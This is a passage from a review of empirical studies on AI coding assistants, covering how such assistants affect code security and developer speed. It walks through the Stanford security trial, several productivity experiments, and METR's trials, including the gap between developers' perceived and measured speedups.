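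Security experience seems to have made people more selective on some tasks. Participants without it copied 22.4% of the assistant's outputs for encryption, compared with 9.2% among those with it. For SQL, the shares were 25.3% and 6.7%. For signing, however, people with security experience copied slightly more (16.7% against 15.0%).

Participants made an average of 4.6 requests per task. In about a third of prompts, they largely reused the assistant's previous output, which could carry a flaw forward. One participant kept feeding the assistant's code back to it and so stayed with the signing library it had first chosen. Among prompts whose output participants used, this reuse was less common when the final answer was secure.

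Only 1.0% of prompts mentioned security or safety, even though the instructions had described the problems as security-related. According to the paper, these prompts came from 4.3% of users. That matches two of the 47 participants, so the percentage seems to include the 14 who had no assistant. The trial had too few such cases to show whether asking for security helped. Pearce and colleagues had seen no improvement when they added a request for security to one of their Copilot prompts.

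Participants could also change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. At the default of 0, the model almost always gives the same response to the same prompt. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed the setting gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who did not. On the directory task, the figures were 50% and 81%.

Only access to the assistant was randomized. Participants chose the temperature themselves, so a higher temperature may not have made their code safer. People who notice a weak cipher may change the setting to get another answer, in which case their knowledge of security explains both the change and the better code. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that people who are comfortable with programming tools might write more secure code anyway, but still suggest that temperature itself may matter. They could have tested this by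 giving participants different default temperatures at random. The same problem affects their finding that people who wrote more detailed prompts produced more secure answers.

Two of the authors also watched the screen recordings to find the source of each mistake. In the directory task, 73% of the assisted group missed symbolic links with the assistant involved, and 15% did so without its involvement. For every type of mistake, the assistant was involved at least as often as not. The researchers counted a mistake under "AI" if the assistant contributed at all, even when the participant and a website had contributed too. The percentages therefore measure how often people relied on the assistant when they made mistakes, not how many of those mistakes they would have avoided without it. Half of the control group also failed to handle either symbolic links or the two dots.

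### Caveats and early criticism

Perry and colleagues consider the large share of students an important limitation. Professional developers may know more about security and have more reason to test their code, because mistakes can affect their jobs. They also note that time pressure and the design of the assistant's panel may have influenced the results, and that detecting subtler effects would take a larger sample. One possible effect, mentioned in the slides, is that non-native English speakers were slightly less likely to write secure code in the assisted group but not in the control group, perhaps because they found it harder to phrase prompts.

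Long experience did not always protect people from the assistant's mistakes. The two most experienced people in the trial were both in the assisted group. The one who left out the authentication tag had programmed for 48 years and taken a security course, and the one who submitted an insecure signature after testing it had programmed for 44 years. Two cases can't show how professionals would do on average, but they are a reason not to dismiss the findings as beginners' errors.

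Megha Srivastava and Neil Perry were more cautious in interviews than in their paper's abstract. Srivastava said the results were not a complete condemnation of Codex, since participants lacked the expertise to spot the flaws, according to *Code-Generating AI Can Introduce Security Vulnerabilities, Study Finds*, a summary on SoS-VO, a site for security researchers. She considered such tools reliable enough for low-risk work such as exploratory research code. Perry, quoted by the trade publication SC Magazine, advised developers who use them to speed up familiar tasks to "carefully double-check the outputs", which is hard for people who don't know what to look for.

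The security expert Bruce Schneier shared the paper's abstract on his blog and accepted the finding, but limited it to "today's programmers using today's AI assistants" (Schneier (2024), *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*). A reader replied that even "today" was too generous, since the paper dated from November 2022. The objection is sound, because by 2024 many developers were using conversational assistants that followed instructions much better than codex-davinci-002.

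Another reader of Schneier's blog summed up the result as "People who had to work harder got better results." Because participants were assigned to groups at random, any drop in effort among those with the assistant is part of its effect on security. The trial did not measure how much each group studied documentation, and effort may explain only some of the difference. If effort does explain some of it, better training data alone would not solve the problem. Perry and colleagues also recommend that code editors show a library's documentation and warnings whenever the assistant suggests using that library.

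## 2023 to mid-2025: From measured speed gains to a measured slowdown

GitHub's survey of early 2022 measured only how productive Copilot's users felt. A year later, in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first controlled experiment on the productivity of AI tools in professional software development. In the experiment, Copilot cut the time for a small programming task by more than half. Most later trials used more realistic work and found smaller gains, and in 2025 METR's trial found a slowdown.

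### A web server in less than half the time

Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In May and June 2022 the team hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork, an online job platform, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Each participant had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, a program that reads a request for a file and returns either the file or the right error code. Twelve automatic tests, which participants could read, checked the result. Timing began when a participant opened a copy of the assignment and ended when the code first passed all twelve tests. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

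The 35 people who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Four people, all in the control group, took more than five hours, but Peng and colleagues report that the result holds without them. The averages leave out ten people with Copilot and fifteen without it who did not complete both the task and the survey. If they gave up because they were slow, both averages are too low, probably more so for the control group, and Copilot may have saved more time than the trial shows.

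The task suited Copilot. Becker and colleagues object that a basic web server is unlike most development work and probably resembles much of the code the model was trained on. The server had to return files from a single directory, and most participants in the Stanford trial wrote insecure code for a similar task. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code, so nobody knows how many of the quickly written servers had the same flaw.

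Afterwards the researchers asked the Copilot users to estimate how much the tool had sped them up. The average answer was 35%, which underestimated the measured gain by 21 percentage points. If they meant that they got 35% more done per hour, which is equivalent to taking 26% less time, the gap was 30 points. The developers in METR's later trial instead overestimated AI's effect on their speed.

The evidence for this underestimate is weak, because 35% lies within the confidence interval for the measured effect. The control group watched a one-minute demonstration video and then guessed how much Copilot would have helped them. Their average guess was also 35%, the same as the average estimate from people who had used the tool for about an hour. The users may therefore have reported what they generally expected of Copilot rather than what happened in their own session.

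### A longer task at Google

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google gave 96 of the company's engineers a more demanding task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers received ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that records messages from a made-up product. They had to search Google's code, write and edit their own, and update the tests until everything passed. A random half switched on three AI features, which complete code, adapt pasted code to its new surroundings and edit code on request. The other half switched them off. The researchers took the times from software logs.

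The task took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without it, a saving of 16%. When the researchers analyzed the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people, the apparent saving was 26%. But by chance, 44% of the AI group and only 28% of the control group spent at least five hours a day on code, and people who coded that much tended to finish sooner. Adjusting for coding hours and seniority lowered the estimate to 21%, the study's headline figure.

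The 95% confidence interval around the 21% runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the study's best estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The abstract's claim that AI "significantly shortened" the time is based on a simpler test without the adjustment (p = 0.038). Paradis and colleagues acknowledge a risk of bias because they were evaluating their own team's tools.

The Google researchers suggest that the speed gain in their trial was smaller than in the Copilot trial mainly because Google's engineers vary less in skill than freelancers on Upwork. The harder task in Google's trial is an equally plausible reason, and neither trial can separate the two.

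### Counting output at work

The early workplace experiments counted output instead of timing people, because completion times are only directly comparable when everyone does the same task, and in ordinary work people do different ones.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed experiments with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting company Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture offered Copilot to a random group and withheld it from the rest for several months. The manufacturer invited everyone, but in random order over several weeks. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are proposals to add finished changes to a project's shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed them.

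Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and across the three companies 30% to 40% never tried the tool. The researchers therefore compared the randomized groups and scaled up the difference according to how many people used Copilot. Without the scaling, the comparison would have understated the effect of using the tool, and comparing users with non-users would have reintroduced selection effects. For example, if an invitation raises a group's average output by 10%, but affects only the 40% who start using the tool, those users' output must have risen by about 25%.

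By this method, Copilot increased its users' weekly pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Commits, the smaller changes that developers save along the way, rose by 14%, but the confidence interval for that estimate includes zero. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* describes each experiment as noisy and notes that results vary between experiments.

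The Copilot field experiments found a 26% rise in output, while the web server trial found a 56% saving in time, so the figures have to be converted before they can be compared. Someone who completes 26% more pull requests in the same time spends 21% less time on each, and someone who needs 56% less time can do about 126% more. On either scale, the gain in the field experiments was close to Google's estimate and well under half of the gain in the web server trial. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, understates this difference when it describes the field experiments as having roughly halved the earlier figure.

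Two smaller studies show how much the results depend on which outcome is measured. In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues studied Ant Group, a Chinese company that introduced an assistant called CodeFuse in September 2023. They paired programmers who used CodeFuse with comparable colleagues whose teams had not heard of it. According to Becker and colleagues, output in lines of code rose by 55%. Pairing protects less well against selection effects than randomization does.

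*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial at a large software company. Some engineers who had never used Copilot were asked to start using it, and others to keep working without it. After three weeks, the new users' average agreement that AI coding tools are useful had risen from 2.93 to 3.51, and that they liked using them from 2.72 to 3.61. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly. Copilot had no significant effect on pull requests, code changes or development time in the company's logs. People can evidently come to value an assistant without a measurable change in their output. But the groups had only 35 and 29 people after the researchers excluded those who had not followed instructions, so the trial could have missed a considerable effect.

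| Study | Outcome | Result with AI | What the outcome can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Minutes until the code passed 12 tests | 56% less time | Security and readability, and the time of people who gave up |
| Paradis and colleagues | Logged minutes on one task | 21% less time, not significant | Later repairs, and work on code that the engineer already knows |
| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests per week | 26% more | Smaller pull requests, if developers split their work differently |
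| Gambacorta and colleagues | Lines of code | 55% more | Longer code that does no more than shorter code would |
| Butler and colleagues | Pull requests, code changes and working time | No significant difference | Moderate effects, and gains that take longer than three weeks |

Cui and colleagues defend pull requests as a measure by arguing that each organization's customs keep their size fairly stable. That may be true, but an AI assistant could change those customs. If it makes each change easier to describe, a developer who used to submit one large change might submit two small ones, doubling the count without doing any more work.

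The studies' results also differ on who gains most. In the web server trial, less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more, although that result was just short of statistical significance. At Microsoft, Copilot clearly raised the output of recent hires and junior staff, but not that of senior or long-serving developers. Paradis and colleagues had expected senior engineers to benefit more but found no significant difference. METR recruited highly skilled developers working on code they knew well because relatively few studies had examined them.

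### 246 real tasks and a coin flip

METR wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, and its researchers considered artificial programming tests a poor guide to that. Becker and colleagues therefore timed developers on their own work. The developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Splitting a task in two or writing more verbose code could not make AI look more productive, because neither would shorten the time needed to finish the original task.

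Of the 51 developers who expressed interest, 16 provided the data. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 commits. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, ideally of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. One task was to fix a sentence-splitting function in stdlib, a JavaScript library. The function returned an extra sentence for every repeated punctuation mark in phrases such as "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes. A forecast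 for a single task can therefore be far off even when the developer doesn't use AI.

METR paid developers $150 an hour. The web server trial had rewarded speed, but METR's researchers decided against this because developers might then have lowered their standards or broken their work into smaller pieces. A task ended only when the code was ready to be added to the project, so the measured time included any corrections after a colleague's review. These projects had strict requirements for style, testing and documentation.

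On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, the paid version of the Cursor editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025. Almost all had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor, so METR gave everyone basic training in it.

The researchers watched a sample of screen recordings to check whether developers followed the rules. In about 16% of the 44 recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers didn't prompt a model. In the 54 recordings of tasks without AI, they broke the rule three times, at least once apparently by accident. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, which is slightly different from the effect of using it. If using AI slows developers down, including tasks where they didn't use it should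 make the measured slowdown smaller.

### Why the raw 34% became 19%

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues define the change in completion time, S, as

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time without AI) − 1

The simplest estimate of S, which compares the average times in the two groups, is +34%. But the AI group happened to get somewhat harder tasks. Before randomization, developers had forecast that, without AI, these tasks would take 116 minutes on average and the other group's would take 106. A difference this large easily arises by chance (p = 0.28), but it still inflates the estimate, because the AI group would probably have taken longer even if AI had no effect.

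The researchers corrected for this with a log-linear regression:

log(T) = α + β × AI + δ × log(F) + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. AI equals 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. α and δ describe how actual times usually relate to forecasts, and ε is the part of each task's time that the other terms don't explain. β is the difference between tasks with and without AI that developers had expected to be equally long.

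Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so β represents the same percentage change for a 20-minute task as for a two-hour one. The researchers convert β to a percentage by calculating e^β − 1. A β of about 0.174 corresponds to a 19% increase, since e^0.174 is about 1.19. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so AI could not have influenced them.

The difference in difficulty explains most of the drop from 34% to 19%, but probably not all. The AI group's tasks were forecast to take 9% longer (116 divided by 106), and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 leaves an increase of about 22%. The remaining three points may come from the logarithms, which give a few very long tasks less weight than an ordinary average does.

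Other reasonable choices lead to similar results. The slowdown is 20% without the 25 tasks that the researchers randomized by a different method in the first weeks, and 21% among developers who finished everything they had committed to. Another 27 tasks had not gone through review when the trial ended, so the researchers filled in the average time that developers spent on corrections after review (15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 without). When they instead assumed an extra hour for the unreviewed tasks in one group and nothing for those in the other, the slowdown was still 14% or 23%, depending on which group received the hour.

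The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39%. The calculation treats the tasks as independent, although just 16 developers did all of them. Methods that group the tasks by developer gave similar intervals, but simulating new draws of both developers and tasks gave a somewhat wider one. Because the lower end is only 2%, slightly more uncertainty could extend the interval to zero. The researchers estimate that a quarter of the developers were not slowed down.

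In a post about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) describes "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust conclusion than the claim that AI slows developers down. METR considered giving its main chart a title about overestimation alone, but decided to state the slowdown too because its researchers were confident they had measured a real effect in these developers' work. They also worried that playing down the slowdown would mislead readers if the researchers themselves were overestimating AI's abilities.

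### What people expected and what they believed afterwards

The developers' forecasts for each task implied that AI would reduce their total time by 24%. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result, offering up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The machine-learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities. Both groups predicted a larger reduction than the developers did.

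After the trial, developers gave a single estimate of how much AI had changed their speed across all their tasks. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast, 0.5 meant twice as slow, and 1 meant no difference. The researchers averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks, and got an estimated time saving of 20%.

The table applies each figure to a task that would take an hour without AI.

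| | Change in completion time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 36.6 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 37.2 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 45.6 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48.0 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 71.4 minutes |

Developers thus believed that AI had saved them 12 minutes on a task that would take an hour without it, when it had added more than 11. The confidence interval for the time with AI runs from 61.2 to 83.4 minutes. Even at the low end, where the slowdown is close to nothing, their belief would be off by 13 minutes, so the evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

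The experts predicted a large time saving on average, even though they had detailed information about the projects and the developers. They had not used AI on these tasks, so the experience of working with it could not have misled them. Their error came from general expectations about AI tools, which the earlier trials may have encouraged.

### Accurate time logs, wrong counterfactuals

The measured 19% also relies on self-reports, because the developers logged their own active time on each task before and after review. Most errors in these logs would not change the result. If everyone recorded 10% too little time, the 60 minutes in the example would become 54 and the 71.4 minutes would become 64.3, which is still 19% higher.

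Errors in the developers' time logs matter only if they differ between tasks done with AI and tasks done without it. Developers who felt fast with AI might, for example, have logged too little time for those tasks, which would have hidden part of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues checked for this by comparing the logs with the length of the screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the recordings. Many developers did not screen-record small corrections after review, which the check therefore leaves out, but these took only minutes on average and are unlikely to have changed the result much.

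The developers could also tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated fairly strongly with actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI allowed and 0.59 for tasks without it. However, these correlations do not show whether the forecasts were right on average, because doubling every forecast would leave the correlations unchanged. Developers can therefore rank their tasks well and still consistently misjudge how AI affects the time they take.

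AI did not slow the developers down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. These subgroups are small, and the researchers warn against relying on any one of them. If the pattern is real, the developers knew which tasks suited AI better than others, but they expected to save time on many tasks where AI slowed them down.

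Because the time logs were sound, the error in the developers' final estimate must lie mostly in how long they thought the work would have taken without AI, which they had to imagine. Someone who spends 71.4 minutes on a task with AI and believes it saved 20% of the time must think the task would otherwise have taken 89 minutes. According to the trial, it would have taken 60.

Developers' estimates in the web server trial and the METR trial were surprisingly similar, given how much the measured effects differed. The freelancers with Copilot estimated a gain of 35% and took 56% less time, while METR's developers estimated a saving of 20% and took 19% more time. Using the tools also seems to have changed people's estimates very little in both trials. The freelancers who used Copilot gave the same average estimate as those who only watched the video, and METR's developers moved from 24% before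 their tasks to 20% afterwards. The trials differed in their participants, tools, tasks and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But these results are what one would expect if people's estimates of the time AI saves reflected their general opinion of AI more than their own recent work.

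## July 2025 onwards: Why developers were slower and felt faster

METR's result, published in July 2025, requires separate explanations for why AI slowed developers down and why they believed afterward that it had sped them up. A cause of the slowdown doesn't necessarily explain the belief, because a developer who loses an hour to bad suggestions could notice and report it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown but studied the belief in much less detail.

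### Where the time went

The developers had recorded their screens, and people who knew both programming and Cursor labeled 143 hours of the video, about 29% of the total working time, noting what the developer was doing to within roughly ten seconds. The researchers then dropped a recording if the developer had broken the rules, if more than a tenth of it was faulty, or if its length differed from the time log by more than 20%. That left 74 of the original 128 recordings, totaling 84 hours.

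When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI (4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (9%). They were also idle somewhat more often, with nothing happening on the screen. Tasks with AI took longer overall, so these shares understate the extra minutes. The technology writer Steve Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, adjusted for this and found that developers spent about as long testing and debugging as without AI, but considerably longer idle.

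If a task takes 71 minutes with AI instead of 60, about three of the 71 minutes are spent waiting for the AI and about six reviewing its output. Those nine minutes are fewer than the 11 added, even before subtracting the time saved on coding, so prompting and idling must make up the rest. One developer told METR that larger changes could take the AI a couple of minutes, and another mentioned spending time on Twitter while waiting. A participant wrote afterwards that such breaks had often used up the time AI saved because they lasted much longer than the wait, though this happened less during the trial.

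The labeled recordings may not be typical. The labelers started with the shorter recordings to get through as many as possible, and according to Newman, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the analysis. If developers lost the most time in long, failed attempts to get AI to do something, the analysis would undercount that time.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues judged five factors likely to have contributed to the slowdown. One was over-optimism, which helps explain why developers kept using AI. They were free to stop, and presumably would have if they had realized it was slowing them down. To explain why AI slowed them down in the first place, the researchers point to the other four factors: the developers' expertise, the size of the projects, the quality of the AI's output and the knowledge it lacked.

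Before randomization, developers rated their experience with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on familiar types of task and on tasks they could do from memory. The researchers call this moderate evidence, and they had these ratings only for the later half of the tasks. Developers' comments fit this pattern. One who maintained a specialized part of a project said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who was using a Git feature for the first time, said the task would have taken three more hours without AI, although the trial found this kind of self-report unreliable.

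Wittig and colleagues found that studies of AI assistants account for developers' experience and task complexity inconsistently, which makes it hard to check the role of expertise against other research.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Even when they rejected one, they had spent time writing the prompt, waiting for the answer and reading it. Suppose each attempt takes five minutes and two in five succeed. The developer then needs 2.5 attempts on average, or 12.5 minutes, to get one usable suggestion, and loses time if writing the code by hand would have taken ten. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code alone.

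The projects' size probably made such failures more common. Developers reported having to find and remove changes the AI had made to unrelated parts of large files. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it. One developer compared it to a new contributor.

Sometimes the AI did not follow even what was written down. A participant implementing a web standard later described arguing with a model that kept adding a numbered constant for a new type of style rule. Older rules had such constants, but the standard did not define one for the new rule.

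The trial can't show how much each of these factors mattered. Almost all the developers were experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards, so there was no group of beginners or small projects to compare them with. The researchers infer that expertise and project size matter partly from earlier trials, in which people wrote small programs or worked with unfamiliar code and AI saved them time. Those trials also differed from this one in tools, tasks and payment.

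### The remaining sixteen

For ten other factors the evidence was mixed, unclear or missing.

| Possible cause | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Developers overused AI because of the study | Several said this sometimes happened |
| The tasks were unusual | They were ordinary work, but in smaller pieces than usual |
| Developers did more than the task required when they had AI | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour (p = 0.16), but those who noticed their tasks growing had a smaller slowdown |
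| Developers chose the order of their tasks | No one reported favoring one kind, but the researchers could not see their whole workflow |
| Heavy AI users avoided the trial | Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant later gave it as a reason not to take part again |
| Developers traded speed for ease | Reports about effort were mixed, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
| First versions were worse with AI | Corrections after review took slightly longer, but not significantly so |
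| Developers used AI poorly | They showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor |
| The AI was slow | Waiting took up 4% of the time |
| Developers got too little out of the models | They did not, for example, have a model write many solutions and select the best, which might have made it more reliable |

Recruitment has since become a bigger problem. METR (2026) reports that, in its next experiment, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

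The researchers found evidence against six other possible causes: an unfamiliar code editor, breaches of the rules, unfinished tasks, outdated models, errors in the time logs and the choice of statistical method. For example, developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI.

In a trial this small, comparisons between groups of tasks are only suggestive. The overall interval, from 2% to 39%, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.079 on the researchers' logarithmic scale. The standard error of the difference between two equal halves of the tasks is twice as large, about 0.158. To be statistically significant, the difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or 0.31. So if AI had no effect on one half of the tasks, it would have to add at least 36% to the time for the other half (e^0.31 is about 1.36) for the difference to be significant.

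With 21 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is as high as 66%. The researchers randomized only whether developers could use AI, not how well they knew the task, so familiar tasks may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways that affect how useful AI is. Becker and colleagues describe the whole analysis as speculative.

### Less effort, or less time?

One possible explanation for why the developers felt faster is that AI made the work easier and they mistook this for speed. One developer told METR that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", and another "didn't really think about some of the problems", but a third noticed no difference. One participant wrote afterwards that getting an agent to produce repetitive tests was like a game and more fun than writing them by hand, though probably not faster. Another compared AI to a slot machine, saying that a small chance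 of the next prompt fixing everything is more enjoyable than slow debugging.

Developers could also have knowingly accepted slower work because it was less tiring. Newman points out that correcting code is often easier than writing it, and that people can rest while the AI is working. This could explain why most developers kept using Cursor. But developers who knew they were slower would not have reported a time saving of 20%, so the perception gap must involve a misjudgment.

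Experiments with simpler tasks provide some support for the idea that people confuse effort with time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, cite the METR trial as a reason to suspect that people misjudge AI's speed. They randomly assigned 836 Americans to do short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or summarizing a text, either alone or with a chatbot. The chatbot did not save a significant amount of time overall, but people who used it rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. A separate group of 401 people predicted the times without doing the tasks. Their predictions were accurate for working alone, but they expected the tasks with AI to take almost a minute less than those tasks actually took.

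Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake a reduction in effort for a reduction in time. They draw on earlier research in which mental demands and pleasantness influenced how long an experience seemed to last. But their experiment does not test this explanation directly. The people who made the predictions had not done the tasks, so the ease of doing them can't have distorted their sense of time. The tasks also took less than five minutes and did not involve programming.

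People don't always report less effort with AI, either. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, let 498 people choose whether to use a chatbot for each task. Those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). This may be because people turn to AI when they find a task hard.

Physical measurements also provide limited support. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) recorded the brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart rate of students who programmed with and without AI. With AI, one measure of brain activity was lower during the first task, and the students blinked more during the second. Both results are consistent with less mental engagement. Skin conductance and heart rate did not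 distinguish the two conditions, and none of the measurements show whether the students misjudged how long the tasks took.

*Beyond the Commit* reports a survey in which more than 100 engineers said Copilot saved them over two hours a week but were neutral about it or dissatisfied with it. Developers therefore don't simply equate a pleasant tool with a fast one, and any confusion between the two would have to be subtler.

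The developers in METR's study rated the effort of each task from 1 to 5, so METR could have examined the question more closely, but Becker and colleagues do not discuss the results. If the developers who found AI especially easy to use also overestimated its time savings the most, that would support the explanation without proving it.

### Anchoring and the missing comparison

The developers' earlier forecasts may also have influenced their final estimates through anchoring, the tendency for a number that someone has already considered to pull later judgments toward it. The forecast saving was 24%, and the later estimate was 20%. The exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers may have remembered their expectations better than the work. In the interview outline, a question about the effect they had expected came just before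 the one about the effect AI had had.

However, the two figures would also be close if both reflected the developers' general opinion of AI. In that case, writing down a forecast would have made no difference. METR could have told these explanations apart by asking only a random half of the developers for forecasts, but it needed everyone's forecasts to adjust for task difficulty.

A more basic problem is that no developer did the same task both with and without AI. Task times vary so much that nobody could tell from a few different tasks what AI had contributed. One participant expected a task that involved writing many tests to take an hour, and it took four hours and 20 minutes with AI. The same person expected a bug to take 20 minutes, and it took six minutes without AI.

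Even a complete record of one person's tasks leaves great uncertainty. Another participant got their own result from METR, and the interval ran from a 40% speedup to a 200% slowdown. The developers' experience was therefore compatible with almost any belief about AI. This explains why the developers didn't correct their beliefs from experience, but not why they overestimated AI. The overestimate must also have come from favorable expectations or from confusing ease with speed.

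In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether using AI corrects such expectations. They had 592 people do two tasks with a chatbot, two tasks alone, or none, then let everyone choose whether to use the chatbot for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were less likely to recognize that working alone was faster. So a little experience with AI made people's beliefs less accurate, though the experiment lasted only minutes and can't show how beliefs develop over months of work.

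These explanations remain untested for METR's developers. They could all be true at once, and each may apply to only some trials. For example, people who confuse effort with time should overestimate how much time AI saves, but the freelancers in the Copilot web server trial underestimated it. Both results fit better with a general belief that AI saves a moderate amount of time.

### Objections and replies

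METR randomized 246 tasks among 16 developers, who each contributed between 2 and 28. The tasks can provide evidence about how AI affected these developers, but 16 people are too few to represent the profession. The researchers also did not choose the developers at random, which they give as a reason for not basing their main interval on variation between developers. The interval therefore describes the uncertainty about AI's effect on this group, not on developers in general.

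Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, is impatient with the long list of statistical checks and suggests that METR could simply publish the developer, condition and time for each task. Recht thinks measurement in the social sciences always leaves room for more doubt, but accepts the qualitative lesson that people are far too optimistic about AI's productivity gains.

Another common objection is that fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it showed a similar slowdown, and leaving out up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks made little difference. One participant also doubted that inexperience mattered much, because Cursor's agent was easy to learn.

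The trial can't rule out that much longer practice helps, because so few of its developers had much experience with Cursor. The only one originally listed with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks reduces the apparent speedup among experienced users to roughly zero.

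Overuse of AI is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the developers knew that METR was studying AI's effects. According to Newman, developers who said they had used AI as normal accounted for only 70 tasks, compared with 119 for those who said they had been experimenting and 57 for those who said they had used as much AI as possible. The slowdown was smaller among the normal users, but AI didn't speed them up. The study itself may therefore have caused some of the 19% slowdown, although the difference between these groups is too uncertain to say how much.

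Developers could also have created a false slowdown by abandoning hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, leaving easier tasks in the group without AI. They left 13 tasks unfinished, seven assigned to be done without AI and six with it. If abandoned tasks explained the slowdown, it should have been smaller among developers who finished every task assigned to be done without AI. It was 42%, larger than in the trial as a whole. Developers also deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. They said AI had nothing to do with these decisions, and the researchers reached the same conclusion after reviewing the tasks, but this evidence is partly self-reported.

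Developers could choose the order of their tasks, which created a possible bias that METR could not exclude. They might have done the tasks without AI when they were fresh and left the others for the evening. None reported doing so, but nobody monitored their whole day. They might also have worked especially hard without AI in order to beat it. Newman argues that this extra effort should have faded as the novelty wore off, but the slowdown did not shrink over time. That makes this explanation less likely, though a steady extra effort would not show up in the trend.

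### What METR did not claim

Becker and colleagues write that their trial provides no evidence that AI fails to speed up most software developers, or people in other fields. It also does not rule out that the 16 developers gained on some tasks, or that they would benefit from much more practice, better ways of using the same models, or later models. The researchers think AI could greatly speed up work on small new projects and in unfamiliar code, where developers lack the advantages that METR's participants had. METR also suspected from the start that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working.

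Early-2025 AI was limited on these projects partly because it left tasks incomplete. In preliminary tests that Becker and colleagues describe, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a solution for tasks from several of the same projects. But they did not meet every requirement, typically because they left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

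## August 2025 to February 2026: Why the repeat trial was hard to interpret

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to see how newer AI tools affected developers' speed. Developers in its first trial had taken 19% longer with AI. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable, because more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI and many of those who took part held back tasks they especially wanted to use AI for.

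The researchers had data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, from 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 worked on a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, developers described each task before a random draw determined whether they could use AI, and then logged their time. But METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and during 2025 many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

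### Less time with AI, or no difference

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
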